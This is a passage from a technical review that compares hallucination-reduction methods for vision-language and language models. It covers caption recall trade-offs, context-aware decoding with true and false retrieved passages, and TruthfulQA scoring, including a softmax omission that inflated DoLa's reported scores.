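A user might accept slightly less detailed captions if they contained far fewer errors. The detail lost by stopping captions early is a useful baseline, since early stopping needs no second pass and no knowledge of the image. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* used different photographs from Fazli and colleagues, but LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding scored nearly the same on both sets, so the results can be roughly compared.

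At about 68% recall, early stopping left a false object in 22.4% of captions, while CEI left one in 31.0% at almost the same recall (68.6%). CAAC left one in 38.2% of captions at 74.4% recall, while early stopping had a lower error rate (34.6%) at a higher recall (76.4%). With AFTER, 10.5% of the objects mentioned were false at 76.5% recall, about the same as with early stopping. On this model, CEI seems clearly worse than ending the caption sooner, and CAAC looks no better. However, early stopping also loses any other details the later sentences would have included, such as colours and actions, which object recall doesn't measure.

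Varying the strength of a single method gives clearer evidence of the trade-off, because nothing else changes. *FADE* (2026) does this with a method that damps part of one layer in LLaVA-1.5's language model. As the strength rose from 0.1 to 1.0, the share of captions with a false object fell from 51.2% to 46.6%, and recall fell from 80.2% to 78.7%. Greedy decoding scored 49.8% and 80.6%, so the weakest setting was slightly worse on both measures.

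*FADE* calls this trade-off favourable because hallucination fell by 6.4% in relative terms and recall by only 2.4%. In absolute terms, the method at full strength removed about 1.7 points of hallucination for each point of recall lost, whereas early stopping removed about three in the milder case above. "Favourable" therefore seems generous, although the differences in the sweep are so small that the 1.7 ratio is very uncertain.

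Some papers acknowledge drawbacks in their own methods. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) says that its training method lowers recall, as most such methods do. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes more conservative captions as a trade-off of its method. In one example, the caption of a kitchen no longer mentions an oven that isn't there, but it is also shorter and less fluent.

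The comparison by Fazli and colleagues is limited because they kept each method's published or default settings instead of tuning them for each model. AGLA's code also samples by default, while the baseline used greedy decoding, so some of AGLA's poor results may come from randomness.

### Perception, reasoning and mathematics

Even high caption recall is weak evidence that the model can still solve other problems. Fazli and colleagues tested this with MMSTAR, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions with four options each, split evenly across six categories. Its designers removed questions that a model could answer without the image. Six methods on three models make 18 settings per category. The changes below are in percentage points relative to greedy decoding and come from the published accuracies.

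| Category | Settings that rose / fell | Average change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse perception | 7 / 8 | 0.0 | +8.0 | −8.0 |
| Fine-grained perception | 4 / 14 | −1.5 | +4.4 | −6.0 |
| Instance reasoning | 8 / 8 | −0.8 | +2.8 | −9.2 |
| Logical reasoning | 6 / 11 | −1.9 | +3.2 | −11.6 |
| Science and technology | 10 / 8 | +0.5 | +5.6 | −10.4 |
| Mathematics | 9 / 9 | +0.4 | +8.0 | −6.8 |

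Fine-grained perception improved by more than one point in only two of the 18 settings. Fazli and colleagues conclude that the methods systematically damage this ability. Their data suggest a loss but don't establish one, because 250 questions are too few to measure such small changes reliably. The average loss was 1.5 points, or about four questions. If the answers with and without a method were independent, the 95% margin of error on a change would be about eight points either way.

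The real margin of error is smaller, because both runs answer the same questions and often agree. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, a trained model gained 1.3 points on all 1,500 MMSTAR questions, with an interval of 0.1 to 2.7 points that accounts for this overlap. If another method's two runs agreed as often, its margin on 250 questions would be about three points, still twice the average loss in fine-grained perception.

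Counting 14 losses out of 18 doesn't solve the problem either, because all six methods on a model are compared with the same baseline run. If greedy decoding happened to get a few extra questions right, all six would look harmful. The mathematics results look like an example of this. All six methods scored higher than the baseline on LLaVA-1.5, where it scored 19.6%, and lower on InstructBLIP, where it scored 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, and most of the changes moved the score towards 25%.

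The study's most striking contrast has a similar explanation. With AGLA, LLaVA-1.5 gained 6.4 points in mathematics and lost 10.4 in science and technology. The mathematics score rose only from 19.6% to 26.0%, which is about what guessing would give, and the science score fell from 25.2% to 14.8%, well below guessing. A model that knew no science would still score about 25% by guessing, so the drop must have another cause, perhaps answers in a form that the scorer couldn't read.

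The overall scores are more reliable because they use all 1,500 questions, which gives a cautious margin of just over three points. Scores changed by more than that in only two of the 18 settings, and both were losses on InstructBLIP, from 32.0% to 28.5% with VCD and to 28.3% with CEI. No method raised the overall score on more than one of the three models. These results give some evidence of harm on InstructBLIP, little evidence either way on the two LLaVA models, and no sign of a general benefit from "better grounding". All three models answered only about a third of the questions correctly, which leaves little room for a decline in ability.

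### Claims that abilities survive

Several papers from 2026 report that their methods preserve or improve general ability. Their tests vary widely in what they could have detected.

*When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) relies on MME alone. Its method raised the total score by 86.9 points on LLaVA-1.5, to 1897.3, and by 45.7 on InstructBLIP. The gain on LLaVA-1.5 probably doesn't come only from reduced randomness, since the baseline of about 1,810 is close to the greedy-decoding score in Yin and colleagues' runs. But a shift in the model's threshold for answering "yes" can raise scores on MME's yes/no questions, and MME can't detect omission, because each question names what to look for.

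Long and colleagues show how far apart the two kinds of test can be. They ran VTI, an activation-steering method, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions rose from 83.9% to 85.9%. For captions they used a combined score, the harmonic mean of Cover and the share of mentioned objects that are real:

`caption score = 2 × (1 − false share) × Cover ÷ [(1 − false share) + Cover]`

On AMBER, VTI lowered the caption score from 76.5 to 47.7. If VTI had removed every false object, a score of 47.7 would mean that the captions covered only 31% of the real objects, compared with 64% for the unmodified model. VCD and OPERA changed the caption score by less than a point on both AMBER and MSCOCO.

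Anand and colleagues tested CRoPS on MME and on MathVista, which asks mathematical questions about images. On LLaVA-1.5, CRoPS raised the MME score from 1,601 to 1,662, but the baseline used sampling, and greedy decoding reached about 1,825 in Yin and colleagues' runs. On MathVista, CRoPS gained 1.5 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 3.2 on LLaVA-NeXT. It lost 1.3 points on Qwen2-VL, the strongest of the three models, which weakens the paper's claim that CRoPS improves logical reasoning across models. All six rival methods lost more on Qwen2-VL, and M3ID lost the most, falling from 56.9% to 52.0%.

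Kim, Yoon and Kong (2026), in *Focus Matters*, change the vision encoder without retraining it by replacing part of the information from image regions that get little attention. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this cut the share of captions with a false object from 45.0% to 30.8%. To show that the method preserves other abilities, they compare results on the MME benchmark for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, where the profile across categories hardly changed. On those two models, however, the method lowered the share of captions with a false object by only 1.6 and 0.8 points. A side effect would be much more likely to show up on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which the MME comparison doesn't include.

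Two methods that do retrain the model were checked in different ways. In *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) used VQAv2, which asks short questions about photographs, and TextVQA, which asks about text in images. Scores rose by less than a point on all three models. If used in full, both datasets are large enough to reveal a loss of a few points in everyday perception or reading, but they hardly test mathematics or logic.

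Long and colleagues made the broadest check, running their own training method on five general tests, including MMMU, which covers university subjects, and MM-Vet, which grades open answers. Six of the seven scores stayed level or rose, and the other fell by 0.4 points. These results make a large decline unlikely for their method, but they don't show whether decoding-time interventions, which change the scores of tokens in every task, cause one.

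### Fewer false objects at the same recall

Some of the trained models mention fewer false objects with equal or higher recall, so reducing errors doesn't necessarily reduce information. On AMBER, Sarker and colleagues' method lowered the share of mentioned objects that were false from 7.8% to 4.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and raised Cover from 51.0% to 61.1%. It also improved both measures for LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen3-VL. Long and colleagues' method, which rewards or penalises each part of a sentence separately, lowered the false share on MSCOCO from 15.1% to 13.4% and raised the share of real objects mentioned from 64.3% to 73.7%.

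When recall falls, one can still compare the model with the original by stopping the original's answers early, at the same recall. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* did this for three trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that early stopping alone reproduced 58% to 86% of the reduction in the share of mentioned objects that were false. The rest of the reduction is more likely to be real improvement. It was largest for RLAIF-V, where 3.4% of mentioned objects were false, compared with 7.6% for the original model stopped at the same recall.

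A combined score can stay level while precision rises and recall falls. Kim and colleagues report that F1 for captions barely changed on LLaVA-1.5-7B (74.2 before, 74.1 after). If that F1 combines precision and recall in the usual way, recall must have fallen a little, because the share of false content fell.

Among the decoding-time interventions, CRoPS comes closest to a real improvement, because it cut hallucination on LLaVA-1.5-7B and slightly raised recall compared with sampling. On the larger LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, it reduced the share of captions with a false object by 4 to 12 points, while recall fell by at most 1.3 points. However, greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B had almost the same recall as CRoPS (76%) when a constant added to one logit made captions stop slightly earlier, and it left false objects in 34.6% of captions, compared with 39.5% for CRoPS. The two experiments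 used different set-ups, so the five-point difference may not be real. Still, CRoPS should be able to do better than this simple adjustment, since it runs three passes for every token.

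## Does following retrieved text more closely make answers truer?

Following retrieved text more closely makes answers truer only when the text is right and the model would otherwise have disregarded it. An answer that is faithful to a photograph is usually accurate, but retrieved text can be false or out of date. Context-aware decoding (CAD), which strengthens the text's influence, lowered accuracy in most later tests on open models, even when the text was correct. The more convincing gains come from methods that sometimes give the text less weight than ordinary decoding does.

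### The same arithmetic repairs errors and creates them

Suppose a program retrieves a passage with a false answer to a question that the model can answer from memory. In this invented example, memory gives the right answer a probability of 0.7, the passage's false answer 0.1 and all other answers 0.2. With the passage in the prompt, the figures are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so greedy decoding is still right. CAD at strength 1 squares each probability from the pass with the passage and divides it by the one from memory:

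- right answer: 0.5² ÷ 0.7 = 0.36
- false answer: 0.4² ÷ 0.1 = 1.60
- other answers: 0.1² ÷ 0.2 = 0.05

Dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.80 and 0.02, so CAD replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A much weaker contrast would do the same, since any strength above 0.13 gives the false answer the highest probability.

Now suppose the passage is right and the model's memory is out of date. The numbers stay the same, but the 0.7 belongs to the old answer. Greedy decoding gives the old answer, and CAD corrects the error. CAD can't distinguish this case from the previous one because the probabilities are the same in both, and neither can any other rule that uses only the probabilities with and without the passage. Such a rule can still be right more often than not, depending on how often passages are right when they conflict with memory.

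The example also shows that CAD changes greedy decoding's choice only when the passage has made an answer more likely without making it the most likely. If there are only two plausible answers and the passage's answer is already the more likely one, CAD only increases its probability.

### What CAD's original tests rewarded

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions with supporting Wikipedia documents, and on an altered version called NQ-Swap. The makers of NQ-Swap replaced the right answer in each document with a random name or other entity of the same type. An answer counted as correct if it repeated the replacement. The baseline was greedy decoding, so reduced randomness doesn't explain the results:

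| Model | NQ, unaltered | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 23.8% → 34.0% | 9.6% → 37.7% |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 22.8% → 32.1% | 16.1% → 36.8% |
| OPT 13B | 29.2% → 32.2% | 18.8% → 36.9% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 85.5% → 82.5% | 73.0% → 77.1% |

The largest gains are on NQ-Swap, where a higher score means the model made more false statements about the world. With CAD, LLaMA 30B gave the false answer planted in the passage for 38% of questions, up from 10%.

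The unaltered questions are better evidence of whether answers become truer. Six of the eight models gained 3 to 11 points in accuracy on them. But those six had plenty of room to improve, because they had answered only 22% to 32% of the questions correctly even with the answer in the document. The two FLAN-T5 models, whose training included NQ, already scored over 80% and lost 1.5 and 3 points.

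Later experiments mostly found losses in accuracy. In *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave four open models the top passage from a real retriever for each question in three sets. CAD did worse than ordinary decoding in all 12 combinations of model and question set, both when the passage contained the answer and when it didn't. On NQ, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 63.1% to 58.4% when the passage contained the answer and from 14.4% to 10.6% when it didn't.

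Some of these losses occur because CAD changes where an answer stops, not because the answer is false. The usual score, exact match, requires the model's answer to match a reference answer word for word. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a strong contrast made Qwen2.5-7B shorten "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Llama 3 8B correctly answered "Sudan" to a question about pyramids but then kept copying from the passage. The contrast also applies to the token that ends the answer, so it can make stopping too likely or too unlikely.

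CAD can also make a more serious error by changing a correct answer to a wrong one. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives the example of a question about who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model answered "Michael Gambon" both from memory and with a passage that named him, but with CAD it answered "Richard Harris", the first actor. This can happen because CAD favors tokens whose probability rises most in relative terms when the passage is added, and those tokens needn't belong to the passage's answer.

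CAD is better suited to summarization, because a summary is judged against its source text. Chen, Wang and Hu (2026), in *SFAD*, tested CAD on both summarization and question answering with Qwen3-14B. CAD raised an automatic score of how well the source supports the summary from 72.9 to 84.3 on news articles and from 59.8 to 83.2 on dialogues, but lowered accuracy on three sets of questions by 2 to 12 points. The large gain on dialogues may be partly because the score without CAD was low. Tao and Agrawal used the same dialogue test on three models that scored 69 to 79 without CAD, and CAD raised the scores of two by 2 to 3 points and lowered the third by 4.

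### Signals that adjust the strength

Three later methods, AdaCAD, COIECD and ACD, vary the passage's influence from token to token. Jiang and colleagues write CAD and the first two of these in one general form, and ACD's formula fits it too. Apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the form is:

`p(w) ∝ p_memory(w)^(1 − τ) × p_passage(w)^τ`

Here p_memory comes from the pass without the passage and p_passage from the pass with it. When τ is 0, the model answers from memory alone, and when τ is 1, the formula gives ordinary decoding with the passage. CAD at strength 1 has a τ of 2. The methods differ in the signal they use to set τ.

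**AdaCAD** sets its contrast strength at each token to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the passage, the same measure that DoLa uses to choose a layer. The strength is close to zero when the predictions agree, which avoids needless changes, but AdaCAD always pushes towards the passage when they disagree.

**COIECD** applies CAD's score only to tokens that seem out of place (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*). It takes a token's surprise, which is the negative logarithm of its probability with the passage, and subtracts the entropy of the memory pass, which measures how uncertain that pass is. If the difference falls outside an expected range, the token counts as a sign of conflict. Other tokens get a milder score, which at the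 usual strength of 1 is the same as ordinary decoding with the passage.

In the published formula, the entropy is the same number for every token, so the softmax in the next step cancels it. The memory pass therefore doesn't affect which tokens COIECD flags, despite what this description suggests. At the usual settings, COIECD flags the leading tokens whenever a second token has more than a quarter of the top token's probability. It also flags the least likely tokens in the vocabulary. In effect, COIECD applies CAD when no token has a clear lead even with the passage in the model's input.

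**ACD** compares uncertainty with and without the passage. Kim and colleagues set

`τ = H_memory ÷ (H_memory + H_passage)`

where H is the entropy of each pass. A passage that makes the model more certain gets more weight. Because τ can't exceed 1, ACD blends the two passes and never exaggerates the difference between them.

Applied to the example above, with natural logarithms and the "other answers" treated as one token, the methods give these probabilities:

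| Method | τ | Memory's answer | Passage's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding with the passage | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| CAD at strength 1 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| COIECD | 2 for these two answers | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| AdaCAD | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| ACD | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

With greedy decoding, CAD and COIECD produce the answer in the retrieved passage, while AdaCAD and ACD produce the answer the model learned in training. AdaCAD and ACD therefore lead to the right answer if the passage is false, but to the wrong one if what the model learned is out of date. In the second case, ACD also makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

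Disagreement between the passes shows only that the passage changed the model's predictions, and both true and false passages can do that. The model's confidence is also an unreliable sign of truth, because a passage that plainly states a false name can make the model as certain as one that states the correct name.

Kim and colleagues offer some evidence that ACD's weight carries information about whether a passage is helpful. The weight at the first token separated unhelpful passages from helpful ones with a score of 0.73 to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But all the unhelpful passages came with questions that the model could answer from memory, and all the helpful ones with questions that it couldn't. The model's memory is probably more certain on the first group, so the weight would partly separate the groups even if it didn't depend on the passage. On NQ-Swap, ACD repeated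 the planted answer about as often as ordinary decoding did, which Kim and colleagues count as a success.

ACD's results with a real retriever are more encouraging. It beat ordinary decoding in all 12 combinations of model and question set, by 1.5 to 7.4 points. With Llama 3 8B on NQ, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 35.5%. The gain came from questions where the retrieved passage lacked the answer, on which accuracy rose from 14.4% to 18.7%. When the passage contained the answer, accuracy fell slightly, from 63.1% to 62.0%. This is fairly good evidence that ACD makes answers truer, which it does by relying less on the passage.

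COIECD has done less well with real retrieval. Yuan and colleagues mostly assume that the passage is of high quality and contains the answer. When they used a retriever's top passage instead, COIECD raised accuracy only from 16.80% to 16.84% on questions that the model couldn't answer alone. COIECD does avoid most of the harm that CAD causes when the model's memory and the passage agree. On NQ questions where they agree, LLaMA 2 13B scored 73.1% with ordinary decoding, 72.4% with COIECD and 67.5% with CAD.

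### When memory is wrong, and when the passage is

Jiang and colleagues built a test that separates the two kinds of conflict. They asked each model about thousands of facts without a passage, wording every question in three ways, and kept the facts that the model got right every time or wrong every time. They then added a true or a false passage. Each model answered 400 questions of each type. These are averages over four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, calculated from the published exact-match scores:

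| Decoding | Memory wrong, passage right | Memory right, passage wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the passage | 82% | 3% | 82% |
| CAD | 46% | 0.4% | 39% |
| COIECD | 65% | 1% | 62% |
| AdaCAD | 77% | 2% | 77% |
| ARR | 83% | 22% | 85% |

CAD is meant for the questions in the first column, where the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right. Ordinary decoding already answered 82% of these correctly, which left few errors to correct. CAD, COIECD and AdaCAD all did worse than ordinary decoding on these questions with every model, though some of the loss came from answers that were cut off or too long.

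In the second column, a false passage cut accuracy to 3% on questions the models had answered correctly in all three wordings. These models evidently already rely too much on the passage, which is the opposite of the problem CAD addresses.

ARR, Jiang and colleagues' own method, moves the answer towards the passage if the top token is more probable with the passage than without it, and otherwise back towards the model's memory. With false passages, this greatly raised accuracy, but only to 22%. The paper reports no loss of accuracy when the passage is right, but three of the four models lost 2 to 4 points when memory was wrong and the passage was right. The average rose because the fourth, Llama 3 8B, gained 15.5 points.

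Jiang and colleagues also tested how well several signals identify which source to trust. Checking whether the two passes had different top tokens did barely better than chance. Comparing their confidence did better, but no fixed value of the threshold τ worked for both kinds of conflict. With τ at 0, Llama 3 8B answered 92% of the questions correctly when the passage was wrong and 2% when memory was wrong. With τ at 0.75, the figures were 18% and 71%.

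The first column doesn't quite test outdated memory. A model that misses a question in all three wordings may never have learned the fact, in which case little would keep it from following the passage. An outdated answer can be much harder to override, as when LLaMA still answered that Argentina had won two World Cups. Shi and colleagues also found that CAD's gain on NQ-Swap grew with model size, which fits the idea that larger models' memorized answers are harder to override. CAD may well help with facts that have changed since training, but showing this would take a test built from such facts.

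Tao and Agrawal's method, NWCAD, mostly switches between the two passes. It answers from memory when the passes agree and the prediction from memory has high confidence, and otherwise it usually uses the passage. It contrasts the two passes only when neither choice is clear, which happened for 1% to 2% of tokens. Removing the contrast made almost no difference in a small test with 100 questions of each type, so choosing a source seems to matter more than exaggerating the difference between sources.

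How much this switching helps is uncertain. When passages contained a plausible wrong detail, such as a nearby year, NWCAD raised Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match score from 36.2% to 66.0%. But when a language model judged the answers and accepted other wordings, the score rose only from 51.3% to 52.2%. CAD scored much lower on both measures, at 11.4% and 32.5%.

### A benchmark that measures use of the passage

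The widest comparison is *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of seven techniques on 11 models. Two of the techniques, COIECD and ACD, are decoding methods. The others are fine-tuning, better prompts, a set-up that uses several model calls to check relevance and faithfulness, and two ways of switching off attention heads.

The models receive helpful, conflicting and irrelevant passages from three datasets. CounterFact consists of single-sentence facts, which are made false to create conflicts. NQ uses longer Wikipedia passages, with answers swapped to create conflicts. In DRUID, the models judge whether real evidence from the internet supports a claim.

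No technique did best throughout. Net gains on NQ and DRUID, averaged over models and types of passage, were close to zero because methods that improved the use of relevant passages usually made the model more vulnerable to irrelevant ones. Several techniques did much better on CounterFact, where prompting, fine-tuning and one of the attention methods brought the score on conflicting passages close to 100%. Hagström and colleagues partly attribute these larger gains to their default prompt, which had no instructions or examples for CounterFact, so a technique could look powerful just by making up for a poor prompt.

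But the main score doesn't measure truth. With a helpful or conflicting passage, it gives credit when the model's answer matches the passage, even if the benchmark's makers falsified that passage. With an irrelevant passage, it gives credit when the model sticks to its earlier answer, whether or not that answer was right. The paper also reports accuracy, and for falsified passages the two measures point in opposite directions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

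| Decoding | CounterFact: follows the false passage | CounterFact: accurate | NQ: follows the false passage | NQ: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.6% | 21.4% | 66.7% | 20.8% |
| COIECD | 96.5% | 3.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% |
| ACD | 2.3% | 85.7% | 56.1% | 31.4% |

By the main score, ACD almost completely failed on the false CounterFact passages, although it gave the true answer 86% of the time. Hagström and colleagues tuned the methods' settings to maximise the main score rather than the accuracy of the answers.

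The accuracy figures lead to a different conclusion from the near-zero net gains. On NQ, ACD raised average accuracy across the three types of passage by 0.4 to 5.5 points on all six Qwen2.5 models, but lowered it on two older models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia. COIECD raised average accuracy on only two of the eight models. The mix of passages helps ACD because a third are false and another third are irrelevant. ACD's advantage would shrink with a good retriever, which would supply far more correct passages.

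The DRUID results for irrelevant passages are very weak evidence because only about 17 of the 4,302 test items (0.4%) are of this type. A single answer therefore changes the score by almost six points. COIECD's perfect score on these items with Qwen2.5 1.5B means it kept about 17 answers unchanged.

### How often models repeat a false passage

How often a model repeats a false answer from retrieved text varies widely with the model, the passage and the prompt. In the CUB results, GPT-4.1 repeated the false answer for 26% of the altered CounterFact sentences and 54% of the altered NQ passages. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 3% and 55%. Hagström and colleagues suggest that a single sentence offers too little detail to override a firmly memorized fact. With a different prompt, GPT-4.1 repeated 96% of the false CounterFact answers, so the low rates don't reflect a fixed ability to detect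 falsehoods.

Tao and Agrawal found the same weakness in GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2. They chose questions that the models had answered correctly without a passage, so accuracy could only fall. When they added passages with a plausible wrong detail, some of the answers became wrong.

*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) reports that the ClashEval test showed models can adopt false retrieved content even when their own knowledge is correct. FaithEval tests whether a model stays faithful to the passage it is given, using about 4,900 examples with unanswerable, inconsistent or counterfactual passages. So a model that repeats a counterfactual passage fails by ClashEval's standard but can pass by FaithEval's.

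Asking the model to be sceptical doesn't solve the problem. Jin and colleagues told five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, that the passage might be misleading and that the true answer should take priority. With ordinary decoding, 57.9% of the answers still repeated the false passage and 25.8% were right. Qwen2.5-14B answered 92.8% of the CounterFact questions correctly without any passage, but 36.0% when given a false passage and the warning.

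### Making trust depend on the instruction

Jin and colleagues' own method, intent-guided decoding, sets the direction of the contrast partly by what the user asked for. It runs the model on the user's prompt, on a prompt to follow the most relevant part of the passage, and on three prompts without the passage, whose probabilities it averages. The token probabilities are then

`p(w) ∝ p_user(w) × [p_passage(w) ÷ p_memory(w)]^λ`

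A positive λ pushes the answer towards the passage, and a negative λ pushes it towards the model's memory. The method starts with a 90% presumption in favour of the passage if the user asks for an answer strictly from it, and a 30% presumption if the user asks for the truth. It adjusts this presumption according to the model's confidence in each pass, and has little effect where the passes agree.

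Before this stage, a filter can replace the whole answer with the one from memory. It does so only if the memory prompts give largely consistent results, those prompts make the memory answer at least three times as likely as the passage's, and the user's original prompt doesn't make the passage's answer the more likely of the two.

The tests used three datasets with correct passages and three with false ones. In every comparison below, both methods received the same instruction to seek the truth. The first two columns of figures are average changes in accuracy, calculated from the published results. The last column is the share of false passages at which the gains and losses would cancel out.

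| Model | False passages | Correct passages | Break-even share of false passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +48.4 points | −2.4 points | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +43.9 points | −4.8 points | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | +29.2 points | −2.8 points | 9% |
| Phi-4 14B | +24.4 points | −4.1 points | 14% |
| Llama-3-8B | +23.2 points | −3.9 points | 14% |

The largest gain was 65.4 points, from 10.0% to 75.4% for Qwen3-32B on CounterFact. With correct passages, accuracy fell in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.6 to 7.2 points. The paper's headline average gives equal weight to datasets with false passages and datasets with correct ones, as if half of retrieved passages were false. These figures imply that the method would make answers slightly less accurate overall in a well-kept collection where 2% of passages are false, though it could help a great deal in one open to spam or manipulation.

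When the instruction was to follow the passage strictly, the method repeated false passages more often, by up to 18 points on NQ-Swap. This makes the answers less true, but it is what the user asked for. In the Ruiz and Okada example, such a method, unlike CAD, could treat "Who was mayor according to this document?" differently from "Who is mayor?"

However, the results provide little evidence about cases where the model's memory is outdated. All three datasets with false passages label the original answer as true, so memory is the better source by design. On these datasets, leaving out the passage beat intent-guided decoding in 14 of the 15 combinations.

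Suppose instead that the training data mostly named Ruiz as mayor and a current passage names Okada. If the user asks for the truth, the method starts out favouring memory, and the three memory prompts would probably all produce Ruiz. The filter would still leave the answer unchanged if the user's original prompt favoured Okada, but the later correction could push it back towards Ruiz. The passage's date or a second independent source could help settle which name is current, but none of these decoding rules takes either as a separate input.

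## Do methods that draw on the model's own knowledge make it more accurate?

Methods that draw on a model's own knowledge seem to have made some early open models more accurate, but most newer models gain little accuracy from them or lose some. These methods are meant to bring more of what the model learned in training into its answers, without a retrieved passage. Part of their reported success comes from how the tests score refusals and long answers. The methods also make a model less likely to use new facts in the prompt, which makes its answers less accurate when those facts are true.

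### Two tests of factual accuracy

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest produced only "You smash a mirror", which counts as true but barely answers the question.

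TruthfulQA comes in two versions. In the open version, the model writes an answer, and a judge decides whether it is true and whether it is informative. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is true but uninformative. Most later papers replace the human judge with a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, which matched human judgments on 90% to 96% of answers from models left out of its training data.

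In the multiple-choice version, a program calculates the probability that the model gives to each of several reference answers, by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Two scores matter here:

- MC1: the share of questions on which the single true option gets the highest probability;
- MC2: the share of the total probability that goes to true answers, when several options can be true.

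*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) tests longer texts by asking a model for short biographies and splitting each one into atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information. The score is the percentage of these facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies. It leaves out requests that the model declines and doesn't penalise missing facts. Min and colleagues point out that a model can therefore raise its score by declining more often or writing less.

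### DoLa's original results

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa, which contrasts the final layer with an earlier one, on four sizes of LLaMA. These are the open-answer results for LLaMA-33B on TruthfulQA, with the last row calculated from the others:

| LLaMA-33B | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| True | 62.5% | 56.4% |
| Informative | 69.0% | 92.4% |
| True and informative | 31.7% | 49.1% |
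| "I have no comment" | 38.1% | 8.2% |
| Informative but false | 37.3% | 43.3% |

With DoLa, the joint score rose by 17 points while the share of true answers fell by six points. Without DoLa, the model often wrote "I have no comment", a reply the prompt suggested and TruthfulQA counts as true. With DoLa, it answered most of these questions, sometimes falsely. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, the model wrote "I have no comment" without DoLa, but with DoLa it wrote that red shoes make it more difficult to hide.

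DoLa also raised the share of informative answers that were true, from 46% with ordinary decoding to 53%. It corrected some errors, such as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed (August 2, 1776, not July 4). With DoLa, about 142 more questions got a true and informative answer, and about 49 more got an informative but false one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer, and the joint score counts the two as equally bad.

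LLaMA-33B was also the only size on which the share of true answers fell. On LLaMA-7B, which rarely refused, that share rose from 30.4% to 42.1%, and the share of informative answers rose slightly too. Both runs used greedy decoding, so reduced randomness can't explain the gain.

By contrast, the original form of contrastive decoding, with LLaMA-7B as the reference for LLaMA-33B, produced the highest share of true answers in the comparison (81.5%), but the model refused to answer 62.7% of the questions.

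### An error in the multiple-choice scores

The multiple-choice gains looked even larger. DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 from 0.41 to 0.64, but Da Silva and colleagues found that about half of this gain came from a scoring error.

The program compares answers of several tokens by adding up each answer's token log probabilities. These are never positive, so an extra token cannot raise the total. DoLa's raw scores become log probabilities only after a softmax, which Chuang and colleagues skipped for the multiple-choice test. According to Da Silva and colleagues, the raw scores were all positive, so each extra token raised the total.

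Suppose the false answer to the mirror question has 6 tokens and the true answer has 10. The contrast scores each token of the false answer 1.5 and each token of the true answer 1. The totals are 9 and 10, so the true answer wins even though each of its tokens scores lower. If all the scores were 2 lower, the totals would be −3 and −10, and the false answer would win. A softmax prevents this reversal because it cancels any constant added to the scores of all the tokens.

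Chuang and colleagues disclose in an appendix that they left out the softmax for this test because the results were better without it. The appendix gives an MC2 of 0.52 with the softmax, but the main results use 0.64, the score without it.

Da Silva and colleagues then reran the test on ten models with the softmax restored. They also tried a sham method that involves no contrast between layers. It makes all of the final layer's logits positive, adds 20 to each and skips the softmax, so that long answers win. The table shows MC2:

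| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa, corrected | Sham method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
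| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

(The paper gives two different baselines for some models. For Qwen 2 7B, the table uses 0.58 from the main results. The appendix has 0.49, but all three of its baseline scores for this model are identical to those of one DoLa run, so they are probably a copying error.)

The sham method beat corrected DoLa on every model. DoLa clearly helped only LLaMA 7B and Pythia, and it hurt both Qwen models. The size of the loss on Qwen 2 72B depends on the settings. Another setting gave 0.60, but no reported setting matched ordinary decoding. Da Silva and colleagues chose each model's settings by its MC1 score on the same questions, which if anything favours DoLa.

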